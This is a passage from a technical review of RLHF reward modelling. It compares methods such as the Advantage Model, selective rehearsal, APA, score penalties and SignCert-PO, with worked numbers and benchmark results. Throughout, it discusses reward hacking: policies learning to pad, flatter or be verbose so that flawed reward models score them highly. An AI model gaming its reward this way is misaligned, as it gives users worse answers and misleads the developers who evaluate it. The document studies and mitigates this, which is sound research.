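| Gap under the Advantage Model's loss | 0 | 0.77 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Preference implied by that gap | 50% | 68% | 78% | 84% |

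Responses that appear in several comparisons can end up with scores that are further apart. For their Chinese data, Peng and colleagues had annotators rank five responses to each prompt. If annotators always agreed on the order, the best-fitting scores would be about 1.17, 0.62, 0, −0.62 and −1.17. These scores would give the top response a 91% chance of beating the worst, but only a 63% chance of beating the second-best.

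**The prompt offset.** Each bounding term contains a single score, so adding a constant to both scores changes the loss. For the pair with scores of 0.83 and −0.83, the bounding terms add up to 0.35, and adding 4 to both scores raises this to 2.43. The loss thus determines the level of the scores for each prompt, which comparisons alone leave open. (Other losses centre scores in simpler ways.)

However, this level is not quite the expected reward in the definition. The loss has no term that fits $e(x)$ to the policy's average reward, so the bounds place zero around the middle of the scores for answers in the comparison data. If the SFT model wrote those answers, zero is close to that model's average reward. As PPO improves the policy, typical scores rise above zero, much as they do with a fixed set of reference answers.

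The penalties apply only to answers in the comparison data. The network's output has no upper limit, so an unfamiliar answer can still receive a score of 10 during PPO. In the length example, the bounds would make the fitted line less steep, but a 400-word answer would still score higher than a 200-word one. The smaller scale would mainly strengthen the KL penalty relative to the reward.

### Selective rehearsal

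The SFT model already answers some prompts as well as the experts who wrote its training data would want, so these prompts need little further training. Peng and colleagues found that PPO made the policy worse on them. Their remedy, selective rehearsal, starts from the initial policy's answers to the PPO training prompts.

A sentence-embedding model called SimCSE turns each prompt into a vector, and the $k$-means algorithm sorts the vectors into clusters, which should roughly correspond to skills such as solving algebra problems or writing a CV. Within each cluster, Peng and colleagues keep the $k$ answers with the highest Advantage Model scores. Without clusters, the selected answers could come almost entirely from a few kinds of prompt. In the batch of two prompts, for instance, picking the two answers with the highest raw scores would select both coding answers and no factual one.

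During PPO, the policy also trains on this rehearsal set $D_R$ with the supervised loss it used before reinforcement learning:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\Big[\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],\qquad \gamma=0.01.$$

The added term makes every token of a rehearsed answer more likely. If the program averages both losses in the same way, a rehearsed token counts about as much as a sampled token with an advantage of 0.01. This effect is weak compared with that of normalised advantages, which are typically around 1, but it is always in the same direction.

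Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of rehearsal as a stronger KL penalty on important examples, but a policy can lose a skill with only a small KL penalty, whereas rehearsal strongly penalises losing the selected answers. Suppose the SFT model gives a good answer with probability 0.2. If the policy stops giving it and otherwise keeps the same proportions, the KL divergence rises only to $\log(1/0.8)=0.22$, because the divergence averages over answers the policy still gives. The supervised loss averages over the rehearsed answers, so if this answer is one of them, the loss grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving it approaches zero.

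### Calibration and win rates

Peng and colleagues based their 7-billion-parameter reward models and 176-billion-parameter policy on the multilingual BLOOMZ models. They trained separate reward models on HH-RLHF, an English dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and on their own Chinese comparisons.

They first measured expected calibration error, the average difference in percentage points between a model's confidence in its preference predictions and how often those predictions are correct.

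| | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF calibration error | Chinese data accuracy | Chinese data calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 69.25% | 4.70 | 74.75% | 5.35 |
| Advantage Model | 69.43% | 3.48 | 75.28% | 3.83 |

HH-RLHF has about 8,500 test pairs, so the accuracy has a standard error of 0.5 points and the difference of 0.18 means little. The ordinary reward model was mostly overconfident, and the bounds shrink the gaps between its scores, which would explain the lower calibration error. Dividing all its scores by a well-chosen constant would also have reduced overconfidence without changing the ranking, but Peng and colleagues do not report that comparison. The Advantage Model did even out average scores and standard deviations across tasks, which a single constant can't do.

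For the PPO experiments, GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the SFT model's on two test sets. The main set had 2,623 prompts similar to those used in PPO. The forget set had 1,704 examples from the SFT test data.

| PPO with | Main set: win / lose / tie | Forget set: win / lose / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 12.72% / 12.62% / 74.66% | 16.87% / 29.28% / 53.84% |
| Advantage Model | 14.87% / 10.38% / 74.74% | 9.70% / 8.44% / 81.86% |
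| Advantage Model and rehearsal | 15.78% / 9.77% / 74.45% | 10.30% / 7.95% / 81.75% |

With the ordinary reward model, PPO produced no net gain on the main set and clearly worsened answers on the forget set. During training, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 fell while the reward model's scores rose, which is the usual pattern of reward hacking.

To see which differences exceed chance, let $w$ and $l$ be the shares of wins and losses among $n$ comparisons. The standard error of the winning margin $w-l$ is

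$$\sqrt{\frac{w+l-(w-l)^2}{n}}.$$

This is about 1 percentage point in every case except the ordinary reward model on the forget set, where it is 1.6. The next table shows how much each change improved the winning margin, with approximate 95% margins of error.

| Change | Main set | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Model instead of the ordinary reward model | +4.4 ± 2.7 | +13.7 ± 3.8 |
| Rehearsal added to the Advantage Model | +1.5 ± 2.7 | +1.1 ± 2.9 |

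The Advantage Model's improvement is too large to be sampling error, but the extra gain from rehearsal is well within the margin of error. The margins assume that the comparisons are independent, but all the policies answered the same prompts, so the true margins may be narrower. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, and Peng and colleagues report no repeated runs. Changing the number of clusters moved the test reward by about 0.05, so that choice seems to matter little.

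### Why the policy may have forgotten less

The forget set does not distinguish lost skills from reward hacking. A policy that has learned to pad its answers will also do worse on prompts it used to answer well, and Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to both causes. The Advantage Model removed most of the losses without any rehearsal, which suggests that lost skills were not the main problem. This is consistent with *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and attributes this to training on the policy's own responses.

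Another possibility is that the policy changed less with the Advantage Model, as it would if the scores were smaller and the KL coefficient stayed the same. On the forget set, ties rose from 54% to 82%, while wins fell from 16.9% to 9.7% and losses also fell. The main set gives less support to this explanation, since ties stayed at about 75% under all three variants. The KL divergence of each policy would help test it, but Peng and colleagues do not report it. A better control would be a policy trained with the ordinary reward model and a stronger KL penalty, stopped at the same divergence as the Advantage Model policy.

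The PPO runs also lasted only 100 steps with batches of 256, so the policy saw 25,600 prompts, fewer than half of the 64,364 available. In later experiments by Fu and colleagues, one plain PPO run began to exploit the reward model only after about 1,500 steps. Step counts from such different models are not directly comparable, but 100 steps are too few to show that the Advantage Model prevents reward hacking over a long run. Only GPT-4 judged the policies' answers, so any bias it shared with the reward model would have gone unnoticed.

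Peng and colleagues marked their 2023 report as work in progress, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Later research tests the idea behind rehearsal, but not their exact method.

### Newer tests of rehearsal

Most of the literature calls rehearsal "replay". Its record in RLHF is mixed. InstructGPT used a version of it by training on ordinary pretraining text, but *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found replay less effective than averaging the parameters of the models before and after fine-tuning. Developers still replay a model's own outputs in other kinds of fine-tuning. For example, the recipe in *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) mixes new training data with answers that the unmodified starting model wrote.

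In the most thorough recent test, *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied how a policy trained with verifiable rewards loses solutions it has already found, even though the set of training prompts stays the same. For each test prompt, they subtracted the current success rate from the highest rate at any checkpoint so far. The average difference measures forgetting that the policy has not made up for.

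They trained policies with GRPO, using Dr. GRPO's advantages, and added a supervised loss on earlier correct solutions, with a weight of 0.1. They favour solutions to prompts the policy seldom solves, because those are the easiest to lose. Peng and colleagues instead select the highest-scoring answers, which may lead to rehearsing skills the policy is unlikely to lose.

Replay reduced forgetting in seven of eight combinations of model and task. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, forgetting fell from 17.5 to 4.5 percentage points, and final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. The exception was a set of number puzzles, where the run without replay stopped learning early and so had little to forget. Replay still raised accuracy there from 31.8% to 58.6%.

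Shen, Milani and colleagues also compared replay with other remedies. At high learning rates, a KL penalty did not consistently prevent training from collapsing, while replay kept it stable. On programming tasks, they estimated each prompt's expected reward from its past rewards, which resembles the centring in the Advantage Model. This improved accuracy, but the policy still forgot more than with replay. A better baseline makes the updates more accurate but does not protect any particular answer.

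These results support selective rehearsal more strongly than the small gains in the 2023 experiments do, but they may not carry over to learned rewards, because a program had checked every solution in the replay set. If a developer instead collected high-scoring answers during an RLHF run, the set would gradually fill with hacked answers, and replay would reinforce them. Peng and colleagues avoid much of this risk by using only answers from before PPO, so their method protects old skills but not ones the policy acquires during PPO.

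### Advantage-induced policy alignment

Another method from 2023 has a similar name but changes a different part of training. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, keep the ordinary reward model and the critic, and replace PPO's clipped objective. Their method, APA, starts from the policy that maximises the expected advantage minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence:

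$$\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)=\frac{1}{Z(s_t)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,e^{A(s_t,a_t)/\beta},$$

where $Z(s_t)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. APA then trains the policy towards this target with a squared error, using the approximation $Z=1$:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{APA}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}-\frac{A(s_t,a_t)}{\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

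The token "down" in the first section had an advantage of 0.95 and a probability of 0.30 under the reference model. With $\beta=1$, APA gives it a fixed target probability of $0.30\,e^{0.95}=0.78$, whereas PPO's clipping sets no fixed target. If the policy already gives the token a probability above 0.78, APA lowers it, even though the advantage is positive.

The approximation $Z=1$ is reasonable only when advantages are small compared with $\beta$. If the other possible tokens have advantages of −0.41, so that the average is zero, $Z$ is 1.24 and the correct target for "down" is 0.62. Zhu and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 in most experiments. With that value, the approximation would give a target of about 4,000 in this example, which is impossible for a probability. They argue that the approximation does little harm because $\beta$ can be adjusted and the policy changes slowly in practice.

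Zhu and colleagues compared APA with PPO on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, using Pythia models of 125 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters and three random seeds. APA reached the highest reward at all three sizes, usually at a similar or lower KL divergence, though PPO controlled the divergence slightly better at 6 billion. The reward of the smaller PPO policies began to fall partway through training, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to PPO's adaptive KL penalty dominating the reward once the policy had moved too far. Without that penalty, the 125-million-parameter PPO policy reached a higher reward than APA, but at a much larger divergence.

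This is evidence that APA trains more stably, but it is weak evidence about reward hacking, because the same reward model supplied both the training rewards and the plotted results. A falling proxy reward also suggests instability rather than reward hacking. In a separate test on questions from Stack Exchange, GPT-4 preferred APA's answers to those of PPO and the SFT model. But APA failed when Zhu and colleagues used it to train on a fixed dataset instead of fresh responses from the policy.

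Zhu, Frick and colleagues used APA to train *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, an open chat model released in November 2023. Training raised its score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that GPT-4 grades out of 10, from 7.81 to 8.09. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 64.3 to 63.9, so any forgetting of that kind was slight. The developers warn that its answers can occasionally be verbose. Nexusflow trained the successor, Starling-LM-7B-beta, with PPO and a larger reward model, so the two releases do not allow a fair comparison of the algorithms.

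APA's squared loss has lasted longer than the method's name. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, identify it with the loss used for the Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They also show that when the responses come from the current policy, its gradient is the ordinary policy gradient plus the gradient of a KL penalty. APA therefore differs from PPO mainly when it reuses responses from an earlier policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that losses of this type generally miss the intended target unless the baseline is exact, which is the problem with setting $Z$ to 1. One later method, OAPL, estimates the missing normaliser from a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt. According to *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026), its advantage is

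$$\hat A_i=r_i-\beta\log\Big(\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}e^{r_j/\beta}\Big).$$

Adding a constant to every score for the prompt raises both terms equally, so the prompt offset cancels. When $\beta$ is large, the subtracted term is close to the group's mean score. When $\beta$ is small, it approaches the highest score in the group, so almost every response has a negative advantage.

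## Penalties on scores while the reward model is trained

The Advantage Model limits scores by adding two bounding terms to the reward model's loss. Other researchers penalise the size of each score, the sum of a pair's two scores, or the average score over a batch. Some instead regularise the hidden states from which the network computes the scores.

### Why scores keep growing

Let $d$ be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes this gap upwards with strength

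$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial d}=\sigma(-d),$$

which is 0.27 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. The push weakens but never reaches zero, so the scores of a pair that the model already ranks correctly keep moving apart.

Disagreement among annotators would keep the gap between two responses' scores finite, but many datasets have only one label per pair, and a large network can fit nearly all of those labels. Once every training pair is in the right order, doubling all the scores lowers the loss on every pair without changing any ranking. For three pairs with gaps of 1, 2 and 3, doubling the scores lowers the average loss from 0.16 to 0.05.

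A label that records only which answer is better contains no information about how large the gap should be. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Thresholds $\zeta_k$ divide the range of possible gaps into intervals, one per level, and the model learns the thresholds along with the scores. For a positive level $k$,

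$$P(\text{level }k)=\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-d)-\sigma(\zeta_k-d).$$

They prove that this loss also has unbounded solutions unless it is regularised. If every gap lies in the right interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same factor above 1 makes every label more probable. Bounding the thresholds prevents this for the middle levels. For example, with thresholds fixed at 1 and 2, the best gap for the level between them is 1.5. But the highest level has no upper threshold, so its best gap is still infinite.

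### Three penalties

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, penalise the squared size of every score. Writing $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\frac{\mu}{2}\big(r_w^2+r_l^2\big).$$

If people always prefer the same answer, the penalised loss is lowest when the gap $d$ between the two answers' scores satisfies $\sigma(-d)=\mu d/2$, which gives a gap of about 3.9 for $\mu=0.01$ and 2.1 for $\mu=0.1$. Like the Advantage Model's bounds, this penalty determines the prompt offset but applies only to responses in the training data. A penalty of this kind did not prevent reward hacking in the PPO comparison by Fu and colleagues.

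Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, penalise the squared sum of a pair's scores:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\eta\,(r_w+r_l)^2.$$

A penalty on $r_w+r_l$, the sum of the two scores in a pair, is meant to give several reward models the same zero point so that their scores can be combined. The penalty is zero whenever $r_l=-r_w$, so the gap between the scores in an isolated pair can still grow without limit. It does restrain the scores when a prompt has several responses. If A, B and C are all paired with each other, the three sums can all be zero only if every score is zero, so the penalty works against the ranking that the comparisons support.

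Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, penalise only the average over a whole batch of $B$ pairs:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BT}}+\lambda\Big(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(r_{w,i}+r_{l,i})\Big)^2.$$

The table compares the three penalties, without their strength factors, on batches of two pairs. The first row contains the coding and factual scores from the earlier batch example.

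| Scores | Average squared score | Average squared sum of a pair | Squared batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) and (1, 0) | 10.5 | 41 | 6.25 |
| (5, 4) and (−4, −5) | 20.5 | 81 | 0 |
| (10, −10) and (10, −10) | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Only the score-size penalty responds to the extreme scores in the last row. The batch penalty is also zero in the second row, because two large prompt offsets cancel.

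### Hidden states and extreme scores

Hong and colleagues arrived at their penalty by studying how a reward model produces large scores. The last layer, or head, is a vector $W$, and the score is its product with the hidden state $h$:

$$r(x,y)=W^{\top}h(x,y)=\|W\|\,\|h(x,y)\|\cos\psi.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is a vector's length, or norm, and $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors. The head's norm starts near 1 and was still near 1 after training in the experiments, so larger gaps must come from the hidden states. During training, the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers moved further apart, and the distance varied more and more between pairs.

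With a head of norm 1 and a cosine of 0.5, a hidden state of norm 4 gives a score of 2, and one of norm 20 gives a score of 10. If an unfamiliar response happens to produce a very long hidden state, its score may be extreme whatever its quality. Hong and colleagues conclude that the spread in these norms is the main reason why reward models overfit, meaning that they improve on data like the training set but not on unfamiliar data. (They call this over-optimisation, a term that usually refers to what the policy does.)

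However, their explanation of how the penalty helps contains an error. They say its gradient for each response is proportional to that response's own score, which would restrain outliers. But if $m$ is the batch average, the derivative with respect to every score is $\lambda m/B$, so all responses get the same gradient. In a batch with scores of 10 and −10, that gradient is zero because the average is zero.

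Over many random batches, the penalty does have a slight effect on spread. If $s$ is the midpoint of a pair's two scores and the pairs are independent, then

$$\mathbb E[m^2]=\mathbb E[s]^2+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{B}.$$

The penalty thus discourages variation in midpoints from pair to pair, but with $\lambda=0.001$ and a batch of 128 pairs, the variance has a weight of only 0.000008. The penalty does not depend on the gap within a pair. Even so, Hong and colleagues found that hidden-state norms had a much narrower spread in the penalised model and stayed in a similar range on unfamiliar data. It is unclear why such a weak term would have this effect.

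### Unseen prompts and unseen response models

To test generalisation, Hong and colleagues took responses from 17 language models and used a gold reward model, ArmoRM, to label 51,200 pairs. They then compared each trained reward model's rankings with ArmoRM's on four kinds of test data: new prompts, responses from new language models, both, and neither.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that reward models with 3 billion parameters put in the right order. Three of the four tests used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, the share in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

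| Test data | Llama 3.2, plain loss | Llama 3.2, batch penalty | Qwen2.5, plain loss | Qwen2.5, batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, same response models | 84.8% | 84.9% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| New prompts, same response models | 84.0% | 85.1% | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Same prompts, new response models | 81.0% | 82.0% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| New prompts, new response models | 80.5% | 81.5% | 79.4% | 80.5% |

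New prompts made little difference to the reward model's accuracy, but responses from new models lowered it by 3 to 6 percentage points. This matters for RLHF because the policy gradually becomes a new model as it is trained. The penalty recovered about 1 point in the hardest test. Among the smaller models, it recovered 0.7 points for the one with 1 billion parameters and almost nothing for the one with 1.5 billion.

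Hong and colleagues also tried three other losses on the same data. The first pushes preferred scores up and rejected scores down separately, the reverse of what the Advantage Model's bounds do. It was less accurate than the plain loss in every test, as their theory predicts. The second, which divides each gap by the size of the pair's scores so that only their relative values matter, gave the worst results. The third, a hinge loss, stops increasing the gap once it reaches a set margin. It beat the plain loss on new response models for both Llama models but for neither Qwen model. If the growth of the gaps were the main cause of overfitting, a loss that stops it directly should have helped more consistently.

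### Effects on the policy

For reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues used the leave-one-out method (RLOO) instead of PPO, with two responses per prompt and no critic. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models. The gold reward rose throughout training with the penalised reward model but levelled off in the second half with the plain one. Both runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, so if the penalty on scores also made them smaller, it strengthened the KL penalty relative to the reward.

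They then moved to 8-billion-parameter reward models and a larger, carefully selected preference dataset from the company Skywork. The reward-model benchmark RM-Bench includes hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, and easy pairs, where the better answer does.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Hard pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
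| 0.001 | 52.1% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The plain model did worse than chance when style was misleading. The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs but lowered it on easy pairs by nearly as much, which suggests that the penalised model relied less on style without becoming a better judge overall. Relying less on style could still help a policy, because style is easy to exploit. RM-Bench reports that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the resulting policy's quality and that accuracy on easy pairs barely predicts it.

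Hong and colleagues report in their abstract that RLHF with the penalised model shortened responses by 40% and raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate by 7%. The 40% is relative to the SFT model, but responses were also 39% shorter than those of the policy trained with the plain reward model. The 7% is a relative increase, from 8.41% to 9.02%. A win rate of that size on AlpacaEval has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the difference could be chance. The plain reward model was Skywork's public release, so other differences in training may also have contributed. The shorter responses are still notable because they came with no loss in win rate.

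### Tests that found no benefit

In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the pair-sum penalty on a 7-billion-parameter reward model for prompts with text and images. Accuracy generally fell as they raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1, so they left the penalty out of their final model. They did not test the batch penalty, which is much weaker, or train a policy against a penalised model.

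A direct test of the batch penalty also found no gain in accuracy. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model. The average score on RewardBench, another test of ranking accuracy, was 72.23% with the penalty and 72.25% with the plain loss.

The main benefit of centring would have to appear in reinforcement learning, so an accuracy test cannot show it. However, the test on images and text shows that a penalty meant only to move the zero point can damage the ranking.

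### Reweighting pairs by distance

Xie and colleagues also traced a training problem to distances between hidden states, but they correct the weight of each pair instead of the scores. For the reward model's head, the size of the update from one pair is

$$\Big\|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W}\Big\|=\sigma(-d)\,\|h_w-h_l\|,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected answers. The first factor measures how wrong the model is, and the second depends only on how differently it represents the two answers. Two correct-looking programs that differ by one bug have similar hidden states, while a refusal and a harmful answer have very different ones. If both pairs have a score gap of 0 and their distances are 2 and 20, the updates have sizes of 1 and 10, although the model is equally wrong about both.

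Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w=\frac{\mu_t}{\|h_w-h_l\|+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu_t$ is a running average of the distances and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids division by zero. With a running average of 11, both updates in the example have a size of 5.5. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss merely by changing the distance in the weight.

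NormBT raised average RewardBench accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points in four combinations of model and dataset. The largest gains, 3.3 to 7.6 points, were in reasoning, where the two responses in a pair also had the closest hidden states. Without the running average, one model's average score fell to 67.8%, below the 72.3% it reached with the plain loss.

In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 402 responses, reward models trained with NormBT selected responses with higher gold rewards than those trained with the plain loss. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy with these reward models. NormBT does not limit scores, because a positive weight never stops the gap between two scores from growing. Some answers have similar hidden states because they are about equally good, and NormBT gives these pairs extra weight even though their labels are partly arbitrary.

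### Preserving the hidden states

A new reward head starts with random weights, and training through it can distort what the network learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore keep the original language head alongside it. Both heads read the same hidden states, and the language head continues to train on the preferred answers:

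$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BT}}-\alpha\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi(y_w\mid x)$ is the probability that the language head assigns to the preferred answer, $\alpha$ balances the two goals and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. That probability stays high only if the hidden states retain the information needed to write a good answer.

The table shows accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Neither HHH-Alignment nor MT-Bench resembles the training data.

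| Training pairs and loss | Similar test data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000, plain | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000, regularised | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000, plain | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000, regularised | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

On HHH-Alignment, the regularised model did better with 40,000 pairs than the plain one did with 400,000. But the hidden states still have to change somewhat. When Yang and colleagues froze them and trained only a new head on the 400,000 pairs, accuracy on similar test data was just 63.8%.

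Yang and colleagues also tested the reward models with PPO. They trained proxy reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a gold reward model, then trained a 2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy for one epoch. With the ordinary proxies, the gold reward began to fall early while the proxy reward rose, whereas both rose with the regularised ones. This advantage persisted when they flipped 25% of the labels at random. One epoch is a short run, but this is more direct evidence that the regularisation reduces reward hacking than any accuracy score. The loss did not limit the size of the scores, so part of what looks like a problem with extreme scores may be a problem with the features used to compute them.

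### A separate output for length

*ODIN* addresses length bias by giving the reward model two heads, one for quality and one for length. Training fits the sum of their scores to human preferences. Extra loss terms make the length head's score correlate with token count and keep the quality head's score uncorrelated with it. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head.

This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, but *ODIN* was among the methods that did not prevent reward hacking in the comparison by Fu and colleagues. Policies trained with these methods could exploit other patterns, such as the grandiose vocabulary of the reply about chip design. Removing the correlation can also discard useful information. In the length example, answers of 150 words really are better than answers of 50, and a quality score that is uncorrelated with length can't fully reflect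 that.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, train a reward model without having to specify the bias in advance. The model builds each score from many non-negative factors and encourages most of them to be zero, so that misleading features tend to drop out. The scores cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit.

### When scores vary too little

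Penalties that pull scores together can also slow reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy learns slowly if the scores of its responses to a prompt have low variance, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

A simple case shows why. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) for each complete response, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The gradient for response $y$ is $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average score. Since $\pi(y)$ is at most 1,

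$$\|\nabla\|^2=\sum_y\pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2\ \le\ \sum_y\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2=\mathrm{Var}(r).$$

The gradient's norm therefore cannot exceed the standard deviation of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that for language models, which choose one token at a time, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as $\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$. By this bound, cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

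A less accurate reward model can then raise the true reward faster. Take three equally likely responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. An accurate reward model scores them 0, 0.1 and 0.2, while another scores them 1, 0 and 3, ranking one of the three pairs wrongly. In the simple case above, the true reward initially rises ten times as fast with the second model. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues also found that variance and accuracy both affect how quickly the policy improves.

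Much of this disadvantage disappears if the training algorithm rescales the scores. Dividing each set of three scores by its standard deviation makes the accurate model about 1.5 times as fast as the other. PPO's advantage normalisation does something similar for a whole batch, so a penalty that shrinks all gaps equally mainly strengthens the KL penalty. Batch normalisation does not help a prompt whose scores are much closer together than those of other prompts in the batch. GRPO's rescaling does, but it also magnifies the reward model's errors.

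Accuracy benchmarks cannot detect this problem because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. The variance of the scores also depends on which responses the policy generates, so two policies may learn at different speeds from the same reward model. Before choosing a penalty strength, a developer can sample several responses per prompt from the starting policy and measure how widely their scores vary.

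## Wrong rankings, which rescaling cannot correct

Clipping, normalising and bounding all use the reward model's score as their only input. If a bad answer has the highest score, none of them can move it below a better one. Correcting the ranking requires other evidence of whether the score is reliable. Researchers have looked for it in the reward model's features, in disagreement between several reward models, in the wording of the answer and in the shape of the reward around the current policy.

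### A bad answer stays on top

Suppose the policy writes three answers to the question about autumn leaves. A concise one deserves a reward of 2 and scores 2. A vague one deserves 1 and scores 0. A padded one deserves −2 and scores 4. The table gives each answer's advantage, here its transformed score minus the mean of the three transformed scores.

| Transformation of the score | Concise | Vague | Padded |
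|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Cube | −16 | −24 | +40 |
| Sigmoid | +0.09 | −0.29 | +0.19 |
| Ceiling of 2 | +0.67 | −1.33 | +0.67 |
| *True reward instead of the score* | +1.67 | +0.67 | −2.33 |

An increasing function never reverses the order of two scores, so the top scorer cannot fall below the group's mean and the bottom scorer cannot rise above it. The function affects only the size of the update and whether the answers in between land above or below the mean. The ceiling does best here because it gives the padded answer and the concise one the same score, but the policy then learns to pad as readily as to be concise.

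Rescaling can still keep an error rare when combined with the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model writes the padded answer a thousandth as often as the concise one. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy makes the padded answer 485,000 times as likely as the concise one on the raw score, but only 0.003 times as likely on the sigmoid. The bound keeps padding rare here only because the SFT model rarely pads, since the reward still favours the padded answer.

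### Advantages with the wrong sign

The padded answer does harm because its advantage has the wrong sign. Ono and colleagues developed SignCert-PO to counter such errors. For each response, the method first calculates the smallest change in the reward model that would flip the sign of the advantage.

For a reward model with head $w$, the advantage under Dr. GRPO is $A_j=w^\top(h_j-\bar h)$, where $h_j$ is the response's hidden state and $\bar h$ is the group's average. Adding $\delta$ to the head changes the advantage by $\delta^\top(h_j-\bar h)$, which is at most $\|\delta\|\,\|h_j-\bar h\|$. The smallest change that brings the advantage to zero therefore has length

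$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with the least favourable value that any head within a distance $\epsilon$ of the trained one would give:

$$\tilde A_j=\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\Big)A_j.$$

In a simple example, the hidden state consists of two numbers, one for substance and one for flattery, and the head gives them weights of 1 and 0.25. A group contains two good answers with features (3, 0), an off-topic answer with (−6, 0) and a flattering answer with (0, 16).

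| Answer | Score | Advantage | Distance from mean features | $\Delta_j$ | New advantage, $\epsilon=0.2$ | New advantage, $\epsilon=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (both) | 3 | +2 | 5 | 0.40 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Off-topic | −6 | −7 | 7.2 | 0.97 | −5.6 | −4.8 |
| Flattering | 4 | +3 | 12 | 0.25 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

The flattering answer's advantage comes entirely from the 0.25 weight on flattery, so setting that weight to 0 would remove it. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the top-scoring answer already has a smaller advantage than the good ones, a reversal that no increasing function of the score could produce. With $\epsilon=0.3$, the update makes the top-scoring answer less likely.

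In each batch, Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of the responses, between 10% and 50%, has $\Delta_j < \epsilon$. These responses get negative weights, which reverse the direction in which the reward model's scores would push the policy. A share of 40% worked best for the smallest policy.

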